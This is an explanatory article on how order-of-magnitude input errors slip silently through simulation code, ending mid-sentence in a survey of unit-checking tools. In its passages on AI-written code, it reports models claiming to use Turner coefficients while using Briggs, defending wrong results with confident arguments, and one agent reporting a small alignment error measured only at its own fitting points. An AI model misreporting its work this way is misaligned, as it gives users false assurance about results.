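# Sanity checks for order-of-magnitude input errors in scientific simulation code

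## Why a correct program can hide a wrong input

A computer simulation imitates a physical system by solving equations that describe it. Engineers simulate bridges, brake discs and spacecraft, usually because the real experiment would cost too much or take too long. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), shows a simulation as input data going into a mathematical model (one or more equations) and output data coming out. The input data describe one particular system, including its size, its mass, its starting state and how well its material conducts heat. Each of these numbers is called an input parameter. The outputs are whatever the user wants to know, such as a temperature or how much a beam bends.

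A program can solve its equations correctly and still give a worthless answer because one input is wrong. Inputs are never exact, and modellers accept errors of a few percent, but an order-of-magnitude input error means the number is off by a factor of ten or more, sometimes by a thousand or a million. Even an error this large is often silent, meaning that the run finishes without a crash or a warning and the output looks plausible. A common cause is a mismatch of units, such as when a handbook lists millimetres and the program expects metres.

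### A copper bar

Take a copper bar 0.1 m long, wrap it in insulation, and start it warm at one end and cool at the other. Heat flows along the bar until the temperature is the same everywhere. The governing equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is position along the bar and α is the thermal diffusivity, a property of the material that sets how quickly temperature differences even out. For copper α is about 111 mm²/s, or 0.000111 m²/s.

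Any starting temperature pattern in the bar is a sum of cosine waves, and each wave fades exponentially at its own rate. The longest wave fades most slowly. It falls to about 37 percent of its original size in one decay time, L²/(π²α), where L is the length of the bar. For copper that is 0.01 / (9.87 × 0.000111), or about 9 seconds. After half a minute, less than 4 percent of the original temperature difference is left.

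If the program expects square metres per second and the user types 111, the diffusivity is too large by a factor of a million, and the decay time drops to about 9 microseconds. The simulated heat then spreads evenly through the bar before a sound wave could cross it, which takes more than 20 microseconds. Comparing these two times reveals the mistake at once, but the tests that programmers normally run on a heat solver do not include this comparison.

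Energy conservation is usually the first check. No heat escapes through the insulation, so the total energy in the bar must stay constant. The program divides the bar into cells and moves heat between neighbours, and whatever leaves one cell enters the next. The diffusivity sets how much heat moves in each step but does not affect the total, so a run with the wrong diffusivity still conserves energy to within rounding error.

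A grid convergence test checks the error that comes from approximating a smooth curve with a finite number of cells. For a standard scheme, this error should fall to a quarter each time the cell width is halved, which is called second-order accuracy. With N cells, and time steps small enough not to matter, the computed decay rate equals the exact rate multiplied by [sin(π/2N) / (π/2N)]². This factor does not depend on α, so the percentage errors, and their fourfold fall, are identical in both runs.

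The curves also keep their shape. If position is measured as a fraction of the bar's length, ξ = x/L, and time in units of L²/α, s = αt/L², the equation becomes ∂T/∂s = ∂²T/∂ξ², which does not contain the diffusivity. A run with the wrong diffusivity therefore differs from the correct one only in its time scale. Plotting software that scales its axes automatically will draw the same curves for both, with different numbers on the time axis.

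| | Diffusivity 0.000111 m²/s (right) | Diffusivity 111 m²/s (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Decay time | 9.1 seconds | 9.1 microseconds |
| Change in total heat | Rounding error only | Rounding error only |
| Error in decay time with 10, 20 and 40 cells | 0.83%, 0.21%, 0.051% | 0.83%, 0.21%, 0.051% |
| Shape of the temperature curve | A cosine that flattens | A cosine that flattens |

### Why the tests pass

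All of these are internal consistency checks, which compare parts of a simulation with each other and use no outside value. A correct program passes them at every value of the diffusivity. Passing is therefore good evidence about the code, but it doesn't change the odds that the user entered the right value rather than the wrong one, and neither does adding more tests of the same kind.

The convergence test can mislead because it often compares the program's output with an "exact solution", which sounds independent but which the tester calculates from the same α that the program uses. A wrong α changes both results in the same way, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

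Inspecting the output is not much safer if the viewer judges only its shape. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model writes a physics animation and another examines eight frames of it. An earlier stage rescales real-world times, which range from nanoseconds to years, so that the motion is visible on screen. This is sensible for an animation, but it removes the difference in time scale, which is all that distinguishes the two copper bars. The system also marked down a correct simulation of a chemical reaction for failing to conserve energy, which that reaction naturally dissipates. A conservation check can therefore reject a correct run as well as pass a faulty one.

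Comparing an input with an external reference can expose the error. The reference is a value obtained independently of the code under test, such as a measurement, a hand calculation or a published result. Many such values exist for copper's thermal diffusivity. Laboratories measure it by flashing light onto one face of a small disc and timing how quickly the other face warms. For copper 3 mm thick, the far face reaches half its final temperature rise in about 11 milliseconds. *Thermal Diffusivity of Metals as a Function of Grain Size*, from the instrument maker NETZSCH, reports 108.97 mm²/s for a freshly 3D-printed copper sample and 116.88 mm²/s after an hour at 1000 °C, against a literature value of 117 mm²/s. These values differ by at most about 7 percent, far less than the typing error's factor of a million.

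### Verification and validation

Simulation specialists divide the testing of a model into verification and validation. *Eilmer* (2022), a paper on a solver for hypersonic gas flow, gives the usual summaries, "are we solving the equations right" for verification and "are we solving the right equations" for validation. ASME describes verification as comparing the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model, and validation as comparing the result with experiments. Conservation and convergence tests belong to verification. NASA (2026) warns in its handbook for models and simulations that a converged solution "is no guarantee that the model meets accuracy requirements", which only comparison with real data can establish.

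Verification and validation can both miss a wrong input. NASA's definition of verification includes checking that a model complies with its specification, which states the equations, conditions and values the model is meant to use. If the specification wrongly gives copper a diffusivity of 111 m²/s, a run that uses this value still complies. Validation can expose the error, since the temperature in a measured bar takes seconds to even out, but only for cases that somebody has measured. Validating a heat solver on copper does not catch a later mistake in the diffusivity of aluminium. This is presumably why NASA scores "input pedigree", the record of where each input came from, separately from verification and validation.

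NASA advises modellers to finish verification before they begin validation, because otherwise they may blame the model for a mismatch caused by the code. A wrong input can lead to the same misdiagnosis. Worse, a modeller may adjust another parameter until the output agrees with the measurement, which hides the error and makes a second value wrong.

### An answer chosen in advance

The method of manufactured solutions is the most demanding of the common code tests. Exact solutions exist mainly for simple shapes and equations, so relying on them leaves much of the program untested. With this method, the tester chooses a solution first, then works out what problem it solves.

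Dudson, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, set out the procedure for a plasma physics code. It carries over directly to the copper bar. Choose any smooth temperature history, for instance

T* = 300 + 10 cos(πx/L) sin(ωt)

where ω is any convenient frequency. Real copper would not do this unaided. Put T* into the heat equation, and the two sides fail to match by an amount

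Q = ∂T*/∂t − α ∂²T*/∂x² = 10 cos(πx/L) [ω cos(ωt) + α(π/L)² sin(ωt)]

Adding Q to the equation as an artificial heat source makes T* an exact solution. The tester then runs the program with this source, measures how far its output departs from T*, and checks whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts as the cells and time step get smaller.

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, say the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Pautz (2001), in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, applied it to Attila, a radiation transport code at Los Alamos, and found mistakes in the input routines and the handling of boundary data, as well as a division by zero when two scattering values were equal. Pautz also found that some quantities converged at second order, although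 the code's developers had believed they converged at third. Dudson and colleagues tested their time-stepping methods more simply, on an equation with a known exact solution. They found that one method that should have been third-order converged only at second order, most likely because it used a less accurate formula for its first steps.

This test does not check the value of the diffusivity, because the artificial source Q contains α. If the tester enters 111 instead of 0.000111, Q grows to compensate, so T* is still the exact answer and a correct program still reproduces it. If the tester used one value in Q and another in the program, the test would fail, but the failure would show only that the two values differ, and both could be wrong.

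In practice, testers do not try to use realistic values. Pautz points out that the manufactured problem need not be physically realistic, since the code treats real and artificial problems alike, and ran several of the Attila tests with material constants set to 1. Dudson and colleagues recommend keeping the terms of the equation similar in size so that an error in one does not mask the others. This helps testers find bugs, but it moves the values further from those of any real material. Their setup for BOUT++ also lets a user run tests and real simulations with the same compiled program by changing only the input file, so the real run uses tested code with a new input file, which is where a wrong diffusivity would be.

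### When a wrong value gives itself away

Sometimes an input error does wreck the run. The simplest heat solvers compute each new temperature directly from the old ones, using a fixed time step Δt. This works only while αΔt/h² is no larger than 1/2, where α is the diffusivity and h is the width of a cell. Above that limit, small ripples grow with every step. If the bar is divided into 100 cells of 1 mm and the time step is 1 millisecond, the right diffusivity gives a ratio of 0.11, and the run is stable. With a diffusivity of 111 m²/s, the ratio is 111,000, the shortest ripples grow about 440,000-fold per step, and within about 60 steps the temperatures exceed the largest number the computer can store.

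The simulation blows up because whoever chose the 1 millisecond time step had a realistic diffusivity in mind, so the step accidentally serves as an external check on the input. It catches a diffusivity ten times too high, which breaks the stability limit, but misses one ten times too low. Many solvers have no such limit because they solve for all the new temperatures together and stay stable at any time step. Others calculate the step from α and would shrink it a millionfold, so the only symptom would be an extremely slow run. The standard fix for an unstable simulation is to reduce the time step, which hides the error again if nobody asks why the run blew up.

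Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe a similar range of outcomes in molecular dynamics, which follows individual atoms in steps of a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Their example concerns a numerical setting and mostly factors smaller than ten. When the instructions ask for 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 is harmless, a step of 3 corrupts the results without crashing, and a step of 10 crashes at once. Their claim that silent errors leave no signal in the output, and that only inspection of the script can catch them, seems too strong. A decay time of 9 microseconds is a clear signal to anyone who has a second figure to compare it with.

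### How large an error must be before a reference exposes it

How useful the second figure is depends on how strongly the output responds to the input. Logarithmic sensitivity measures this. For an input p and an output y it is

S = (p/y) × (dy/dp)

and where S is constant, y is proportional to p to the power S. Multiply the input by k, and the output changes by a factor of k^S. The bar's decay time has S = −1 for the diffusivity and S = 2 for the length, so a length entered a thousand times too large makes the decay a million times too slow.

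Suppose now that the external reference is good to within a factor u, and let k be the size of the input error as a factor above one, whichever direction it goes. The comparison catches the error only if

k^|S| > u

which means that the smallest error it can catch is u^(1/|S|). For sensitivities of one half and below, a rough reference lets through errors well above tenfold:

| Sensitivity (absolute value) | Smallest error caught, reference good to 10% (u = 1.1) | Smallest error caught, reference good to a factor of 5 |
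|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 5-fold |
| 1/2 | 1.2-fold | 25-fold |
| 1/4 | 1.5-fold | 625-fold |

A sensitivity of 1/2 is common in diffusion problems. The depth to which heat penetrates a thick block grows as √(αt), reaching about 1 cm in the first second for copper. If the diffusivity is ten times too large, the depth comes out 3.2 times too large, which passes a factor-of-five tolerance. The rule is, if anything, optimistic, since it assumes that a correct run would match the reference exactly. If the correct output is already at the low edge of the tolerance, an input error that raises the output must raise it by more than a factor of u², here 25, before the comparison fails. In the penetration example, that takes a 625-fold error in the diffusivity.

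Sensitivity depends on both the input and the output, so the choice of output can determine whether an error shows. The average temperature of the insulated bar has S = 0 for the diffusivity. No error in α of any size will change it, so checking it is equivalent to the energy check. S can also vary with the value of the input. One minute into the run, only 0.14 percent of the initial temperature difference should remain. If the diffusivity is ten times too low, 52 percent remains, which is easy to spot. If it is a million times too high, nothing remains, and few people would question the difference between zero and 0.14 percent.

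Errors in two inputs can also cancel. If a user enters the bar's length as 100 and its diffusivity as 111, the program still gives the correct decay time of 9.1 seconds, because both values are in millimetre units. Only outputs that involve a length will look odd to a reader who expects metres. A correct decay time therefore supports the value of L²/α but does not confirm L or α individually.

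## How wrong values get into simulation code

The user who typed 111 for the copper bar took the right digits from a handbook but didn't convert the units. Studies of AI models that write simulation code have documented several other ways wrong values get in. Three of the five in the table below are also unit mistakes, but they start with a published paper, a setting at the top of the program's input file, and a number someone knows by heart.

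| Route | Value entered | Value needed | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper and a program use different units | Box size 100 | 100,000 | 1,000-fold |
| The writer assumes the usual unit system | Speed 2000 | 20 | 100-fold |
| A placeholder stays in | Atomic spacing 1 Å | 3.3 to 4.05 Å | 3- to 4-fold in length, 36- to 66-fold in density |
| A familiar constant loses its unit | Molar mass 12 | 0.012 | 1,000-fold |
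| A rate constant has no source | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Unknown, later set to 8.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 53-fold, against the later value |

### A paper and a program with different units

Cosmologists simulate the growth of galaxies by following particles of matter inside a cube of space. Their papers usually give the cube's width in megaparsecs divided by h. A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years, and h is a number near 0.7 that represents how fast the universe expands. The simulation program MP-GADGET reads the width in kiloparsecs divided by h, a unit a thousand times smaller, so a width of 100 in a paper has to be entered as 100,000 in the input file.

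Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *SIMAGENTS*, built a system of GPT-4 agents that reads a cosmology paper and writes the input files for MP-GADGET. To show the effect of a unit error, they compared a simulation in the correct box with one in a box a thousand times too narrow, with all other inputs the same. The correct box is about 470 million light years across and has room for thousands of galaxies. The wrong one is about 470,000 light years across, less than a fifth of the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Both simulations produced images of clumped matter, but with drastically different structures.

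The system's test set covered 41 published simulations. Zhang and colleagues counted "value errors", plausible-looking entries with a wrong value or unit, but did not separate tenfold errors from smaller ones. A single GPT-4 agent with both the paper and the software manual made 0.97 value errors per simulation. Two identical agents with both documents, instructed to discuss their answers, made 1.21. The number fell to 0.46 only when one agent specialised in physics and saw just the paper, while the other specialised in software and saw just the manual. Discussion by itself did not help, presumably because identical agents with the same documents tend to misread the same line.

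### A unit system assumed from habit

In LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, a line near the top of each input script sets the units for every later number. In the unit system called "metal", lengths are in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and times in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a speed of 1 means 1 Å/ps, or 100 metres per second.

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight AI models to write ten LAMMPS scripts for each of three tasks. In the hardest task, a niobium projectile hits a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second, which is 20 in the script's units of ångströms per picosecond. The models frequently entered the speed in metres per second, as 2000, which launches the projectile at 200 kilometres per second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so each projectile atom arrives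 with about 19,000 electronvolts instead of about 2, when roughly 7 is enough to pull an atom out of solid niobium.

A reviewer could easily miss this error, because 2000 is the value the task description leads them to expect. The line that makes it wrong is elsewhere in the file and is itself correct.

Only one of the 80 scripts for the impact task was fully correct, and it was written by GPT-5, released in August 2025. Besides wrong numbers, many scripts used the wrong formula for the forces between atoms or put the projectile and target in the wrong places. Newer models did better on the easier tasks. Across all three tasks, 27 percent of scripts from the five models released before 2026 met every physical requirement, compared with 46 percent from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in March and April 2026. The models had a single attempt at each script and could not run it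 to correct it. When Holbrook and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for checking scripts, five of their six scripts were correct, including one for the impact task.

### A placeholder that nobody replaced

To build a crystal, LAMMPS needs a lattice constant, the width of the smallest repeating block of atoms. It is 4.05 Å for aluminium, 3.52 Å for nickel and 3.30 Å for niobium. Holbrook and colleagues left the models to supply this value, and in many scripts the models wrote 1 Å. That is too small by a factor of three or four, which is less than an order of magnitude, but density depends on the cube of the length, so the simulated niobium is 36 times too dense and the aluminium 66 times. The models also sometimes used generic values for the time step and for the settings that control how quickly temperature and pressure adjust, and some of these were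 wrong by orders of magnitude.

A placeholder differs from a failed conversion because there is no original value to recover. The niobium script has a spacing of 1 because it needed a number in that position and LAMMPS accepts 1, not because someone looked up the real spacing and converted it incorrectly.

The one incorrect script from the trial with the checking tool had a related fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied the size of the simulation box by the lattice constant one time too many, which made the box 3.3 times too large in each direction and 36 times too large in volume. The script passed every automated check, including a trial run of ten time steps, and a human expert found the error afterwards. With a typical step of 1 femtosecond, a projectile at the correct speed moves 0.2 Å in ten steps, but the gap to the target is 15 Å, so such a run shows that the program starts and ends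 long before the impact.

### The graphene reactor study

The other two routes come from a project that documented its mistakes unusually well. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a newcomer built a simulation of a graphene reactor with AI help. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and it can be made by passing methane and hydrogen over hot copper foil. The reactor is a tube 60 centimetres long, and a furnace heats its middle section to 1,273 kelvin. Its dimensions and operating conditions came from an earlier experiment.

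The newcomer had studied electrical engineering and knew basic Python and C, but had taken no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. They had also never used MOOSE, the open-source simulation framework chosen for the project. The newcomer worked in April and May 2026 with two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (replaced by GPT-5.5 partway through) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

At first the newcomer asked each assistant for the whole simulation in a single prompt. None of the resulting programs converged on a solution. The newcomer then built the model in six stages:

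1. the temperature along the tube
2. the spread of methane
3. the flow of gas
4. heat and flow together
5. methane transport in a gas whose density varies
6. the growth of graphene on the copper

The model had to pass a numerical test, fixed in advance, at each stage before the next one began. The newcomer went through the six stages twice with each assistant. In one version the assistant received only the geometry and operating conditions, and in the other it also received four rules from published research, such as which form of the transport equation to use.

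The four runs took 71 prompts in all. GPT needed 36 without the rules and 9 with them, and Claude needed 16 and 10. Most of the saving came in the last stage, where GPT's prompts fell from 23 to 2 and Claude's from 11 to 4. The newcomer sorted every failure that needed human correction into one of eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | The two axes of the reactor swapped |
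| Missing physics | No term for methane carried along by the gas |
| Wrong use of the software | A density supplied to a component that does not accept one |
| Form of the equation | A constant-density equation in a gas whose density changes fourfold |
| Units and parameters | Molar mass in the wrong unit |
| Numerical stability | A time step that grew too quickly |
| Links between parts of the model | The inlet methane level typed in where the local level belonged |
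| Confident misvalidation | A detailed physical argument in defence of a wrong result |

The four rules removed many of the errors in the equations but did not remove the unit errors. This is unsurprising, since every rule concerned chemistry or equations and none contained a numerical input.

### A familiar constant without its unit

Carbon has a molar mass of 12 grams per mole, and most people who have studied chemistry remember the 12. Formulas in SI units need kilograms per mole, so the correct entry is 0.012. The density of an ideal gas, for example, is

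ρ = pM / (RT)

where p is the pressure, M the molar mass, R the gas constant and T the temperature. Density is proportional to M, so a molar mass a thousand times too large makes the gas a thousand times too dense.

Claude made this mistake in the final stage of the run with the literature rules. It treated carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole, so a reaction calculation was off by a factor of about 1,000. Chiang and He class this as a unit error and give no indication that anyone misread a table. That makes it harder to trace than the cosmology error, which a reader can find by comparing the units in the paper with those in the input file. The molar mass may have no source document to check against, and its digits look right to anyone who knows the periodic table.

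Besides the wrong molar mass, another line in that part of the code inverted the density formula. If the two errors partly cancelled, correcting only one would make the output look worse.

### A rate constant without a source

The speed of a chemical reaction usually follows the Arrhenius equation,

k = A exp(−E / RT)

where k is the rate constant, E is the activation energy (the barrier the molecules must overcome) and A is a multiplier called the pre-exponential factor. For the step that deposits carbon on the copper, GPT supplied a value of A so low that the simulation showed no visible deposition. The newcomer's run reached a working model after A was about 53 times larger.

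The factor of 53 is less reliable than the factor of 1,000 for the molar mass. Chiang and He call the new value a "plausibility adjustment" and say that no experiment supports it. The factor of 53 is therefore the ratio between GPT's guess and a value that made the simulation behave as expected. The true value for this reactor could be far from both.

Activation energies carry a further risk because the rate constant k depends on them exponentially. An activation energy E that is wrong by much less than a factor of ten can make k wrong by more than a factor of ten. At the furnace temperature, the logarithmic sensitivity of k to E, which is −E/RT, is about −6.5 for the 68.7 kilojoules per mole that GPT used. A change of 24 kilojoules per mole, roughly a third of E, changes the rate tenfold.

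In the finished models, a single constant is a poor guide to the reaction rate. For the reaction in which hydrogen removes carbon, the two GPT versions have pre-exponential factors that differ tenfold, both proposed by the AI. The version with the smaller factor also has the lower activation energy, 60 rather than 80 kilojoules per mole. At 1,273 kelvin these differences nearly cancel, and the two rate constants are within a factor of 1.5. They would not agree this closely at a very different temperature.

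A citation does not guarantee that a value is correct. The Claude version uses an activation energy of 154 kilojoules per mole for deposition, more than twice the value in the GPT version, yet Chiang and He attribute both values to the same 2011 paper. The rate law is in terms of pressure in one version and concentration in the other, but converting between them changes the activation energy by only about RT, or 11 kilojoules per mole.

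### What a single case can establish

The reactor study is good evidence that these errors happen and that a simulation can run smoothly despite them, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because one person built one kind of model, with one run for each combination of assistant and instructions. The same person also classified the failures. What they learned in one run could help them in the next, so practice may explain some of the reduction in prompts, along with the literature rules.

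Chiang and He also suggest that GPT lets wrong values through, such as an inlet velocity about four times too high, while Claude argues for wrong results. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. Their own records also make it less clear, since the detailed failure log lists a molar-mass error in one of the GPT runs, and they mention elsewhere a 53-fold correction to the deposition constant in a Claude run.

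The molar-mass error is probably the finding most relevant to other projects, because it doesn't depend on graphene or MOOSE. The same error can occur in any code that mixes chemistry with SI units.

### How often models make these mistakes

Larger tests give a better idea of frequency, although none of them measures order-of-magnitude input errors in simulations directly.

The closest evidence on how language models put wrong values into simulation code is a September 2026 test of unit conversion in word problems. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download) on simple problems in two versions that differed only in their units. On 1,000 problems with converted units, four of the models scored between 97 and 99.9 percent. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, scored 98 percent on the original versions but 70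 percent on the converted ones. Of its 301 errors on the converted problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total length in metres. The model multiplied correctly but did not convert to metres, so it answered 3,630 instead of 36.3.

The difference may come from the length of the answers. Mistral Small 4 typically used 11 tokens (short pieces of text) on these problems, against 53 for the system with the next shortest answers and more than 160 for the others, so it had little room to write out a conversion. Model size does not explain it, since the smallest system had about a thirtieth as many parameters as Mistral Small 4 and scored 99.8 percent. Atta-Duncan cautions that the outputs do not reveal the cause, and most of the errors came from two kinds of problem. The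 result shows that power-of-ten slips can be common in a particular model under particular settings, but not that they are common in general, and the test included no frontier model.

Stronger language models are very reliable at standard calculations. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026), Ran, Ma and colleagues collected 436 problems from atmospheric and environmental science textbooks and required models to answer by writing a Python function. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on solved 97.6 percent, while the weakest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-72B, solved 41.1 percent.

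The researchers then changed one condition in some problems so that the textbook method no longer applied, for instance by pushing an approximation outside the range where it is accurate. When a model could solve the original problem, its failure rate on the altered version ranged from 36 percent for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3 percent for the strongest. But in the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong number that Ran and colleagues had predicted from the textbook method.

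In one problem from this benchmark, models had to calculate how smoke spreads from a chimney on an overcast night, using a specified set of published spreading coefficients named after the meteorologist Bruce Turner. Several strong models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, calculated the coefficients from a different set, known as Briggs, while claiming to have used Turner's. Only 2 of 48 attempts were correct. A code comment naming a value's source is therefore weak evidence that the value came from there.

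Agents that operate scientific software can also run a sound calculation with a wrong setting. *OSWorld-Science*, a benchmark published in September 2026, covers 146 tasks in programs for chemistry, medicine, physics and other fields. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest mean score at 73.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 57.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 57.4 percent.

Most failures in the simulation programs were easy to notice. The benchmark includes 336 runs in OpenFOAM, a program for fluid flow, and ANSYS, a suite for engineering simulation. The agent delivered no result in 157 of them. Another 143 earned full marks, 13 produced a faulty file, and 22 produced a properly formed file with wrong contents. About one in eight of the properly formed files were therefore wrong. This figure pools strong and weak models and covers every kind of mistake, so the share due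 to bad inputs must be smaller.

Quiet failures also occur in tasks that use other programs. Five agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, managed to open a chemical spectrum in an analysis program. All five copied the program's automatic grouping of the signals, which merged two that should have been separate, even though the instructions had asked them to deal with overlapping signals explicitly. Copying the automatic grouping is much like leaving a placeholder in a script.

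In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to line up a radar image with a photograph of the same area. It reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, but this only checked internal consistency, because it had measured the error at the same four points it used to align the images. At 104 independent points, the error was 216 pixels, 77 times as large.

### Human precedents

People made mistakes of this kind long before AI models wrote code, and they still do. A well-known recent example comes from outside simulation. In *From e-waste to living space*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) measured flame retardants in black plastic household items, including kitchen utensils. They estimated that a person using such utensils could take in 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day, and compared this with a US Environmental Protection Agency safety limit.

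The daily limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which comes to 420,000 nanograms for a 60-kilogram adult. The paper used the right inputs but gave the product as 42,000, so the estimated intake seemed to be more than 80 percent of the limit when it was about 8 percent. Anyone could have checked the multiplication in a few seconds, but the error got through peer review and into widespread news coverage before the authors published a correction. In it, they maintained that the error did not affect their overall conclusion.

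Nuclear engineers have studied a broader version of the problem since at least the early 1990s. They use large computer codes to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident, for example after a cooling pipe breaks. In exercises organised by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, teams from different countries simulated the same experiment and compared their predictions with measurements. Teams that used the same code often got noticeably different answers, which the engineers named the user effect.

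*User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke, 1993) examines how users affect the results of simulations. Users have to decide how to divide the plant into cells, which optional physical models to switch on, and what values to enter where the specification is unclear. They also make plain input mistakes. Even with experienced teams and codes that had been tested for years, the results depended on who prepared the input, though most of the differences were not order-of-magnitude errors.

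## Checking units and dimensions

Missed unit conversions gave copper a diffusivity of 111, made the cosmology box a thousand times too narrow and made the niobium projectile a hundred times too fast. Software can catch some of these mistakes by tracking the units of every quantity in a program. The idea comes from pen-and-paper physics, where scientists check an equation by following its dimensions through each step. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a unit is a chosen size of it, such as the metre or the millimetre. An equation that adds a length to a time is wrong whatever the numbers are.

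### How the check works

The software gives every quantity a list of exponents, one for each base dimension. The international system of units (SI) has seven base dimensions, but length, mass and time are enough for mechanics. A speed is a length divided by a time, so its list is (1, 0, −1). An energy in joules is kg m²/s², or (2, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing subtracts them (McKeever, 2022). Two quantities can be added, compared or assigned to each other only if their lists are equal.

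Contrastin, Orchard and colleagues (2015), in *Units-of-measure Correctness in Fortran Programs*, demonstrate the method on a small program that calculates the energy of a falling object and contains a deliberate mistake. In simplified form it reads:

```
potential = mass * g * height
kinetic   = 0.5 * mass * speed
total     = potential + kinetic
```

The second line should square the speed. Suppose the programmer declares units for the mass (kg), g (m/s²), the speed (m/s) and the potential energy (joules), and nothing else. The software treats the missing exponents as unknowns and writes an equation for each line and each dimension. For length, with h, k and t as the exponents of height, kinetic and total, the equations are:

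- line 1: 2 = 0 + 1 + h, so h = 1
- line 2: k = 0 + 0 + 1, so k = 1
- line 3: t = 2 and t = k

The first equation and its counterparts for mass and time show that height is a length, although nobody declared it as one. The other two equations contradict each other because t cannot be both 2 and 1. The time exponents also conflict (−2 and −1), but the mass exponents match.

A real program can produce thousands of equations, so the tools use Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another to isolate each unknown. A unit mistake then appears as an impossible equation such as 0 = 1. The programmer has to declare some units before the check can find a mistake, because without any declarations, setting every exponent to zero satisfies all the equations.

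For a 3 kg object at a height of 4.2 metres, falling at 4 metres per second, the missing square lowers the computed energy from the correct 148 joules to 130. A reader could easily overlook an error of 12 percent, but the unit check finds it at once.

Suppose the formula is right, but the user enters a 3 kg mass as 3,000 because they are thinking in grams. The energy comes out a thousand times too large, but the dimensional check still passes because its equations contain only exponents, not the value of the mass.

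### Telling millimetres from metres

Metres and millimetres have the same dimension, so a check based on dimensions alone cannot tell them apart. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot. To predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle, the code subtracted a distance in metres from one in centimetres, so the autopilot could fail to detect that the drone would pass too close. Earlier checkers would accept the subtraction because both values are lengths.

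The remedy is to store one more number with each quantity, the base-10 logarithm of the unit's size. This is 0 for a metre and −2 for a centimetre. Multiplying two quantities adds these logarithms, just as it adds the exponents, so the same kind of linear equation handles both. The ArduPilot code fails the check because 0 and −2 do not match. For the copper bar, the logarithm is −6 for mm²/s and 0 for m²/s, and the difference of six corresponds to the missing factor of a million.

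In chemistry, the exponent in the Arrhenius equation, E/RT, must be a pure number. If E is 68.7 kilojoules per mole and the gas constant R is in joules, the dimensions still cancel, so a dimension check passes. A unit check reveals a leftover factor of 10³. Without the conversion, the reaction in the graphene furnace would run about 650 times too fast.

Jiang and Su's 2006 checker for C, *Osprey*, already used logarithms in this way to test conversion factors. One of their test programs converted miles to metres by multiplying by 1,682 instead of about 1,609, and Osprey reported a leftover factor of 1.045. This works because the definitions of the two units fix the right factor, so the same check can't be used on a value such as the diffusivity of copper, which no definition fixes.

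A unit check also depends on the unit the user declares. If a user types 111 and declares it as m²/s, the quantity is valid, as is the molar mass of "12 kg/mol" in the graphene study. The check compares the declared unit with the other units in the program, and these agree.

### Where the tools get their units

Since the 1970s, programmers have built many unit checkers. They differ mainly in who supplies the units and when the check happens.

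| Tool | Language | Source of the units | Time of the check | Separates millimetres from metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F# | F# | Types in the code | Before the run | Yes |
| Pint, Astropy | Python | Labels attached to each number | During the run | Yes |
| CamFort | Fortran | Comments in the code | Before the run | Yes |
| Osprey | C | Annotations in the code | Before the run | Yes |
| Phriky-Units | C++ | Shared robotics libraries | Before the run | No |
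| SA4U | C and C++ | Message definitions and simulated flights | Before the run | Yes |

F# builds the check into the language, following work that the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy published in the 1990s. A programmer writes 2.0<kg> for two kilograms, and the compiler reports an error if the code adds it to a number in seconds or to a plain 4.0, which it treats as dimensionless. This makes units awkward to add to existing code, since labelling one function can force the programmer to change every line that calls it.

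Most languages have no such feature, so programmers use libraries. *Quantity Checking through Unit of Measurement Libraries, Current Status and Future Directions* (McKeever, Paçaci and Bennich-Björkman) gives an example of the error these libraries are meant to prevent. One programmer stores a mass of 10 tonnes as the number 10 and notes the unit in a comment. A second multiplies it by an acceleration of 10 m/s² and reads the result as 100 newtons, when the true force is 100,000 newtons. The Python library Pint stores the unit with the number and converts where necessary, so 3 metres plus 4 centimetres gives 3.04 metres. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, has a similar feature. Both check each operation at run time, which slows the program and covers only the lines that a particular run reaches.

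CamFort, a checker for Fortran, reads units from comments, which compilers ignore. A scientist can therefore label an old program a little at a time without changing how it runs. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, tried it on three parts of the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, which has more than half a million lines of Fortran. They found:

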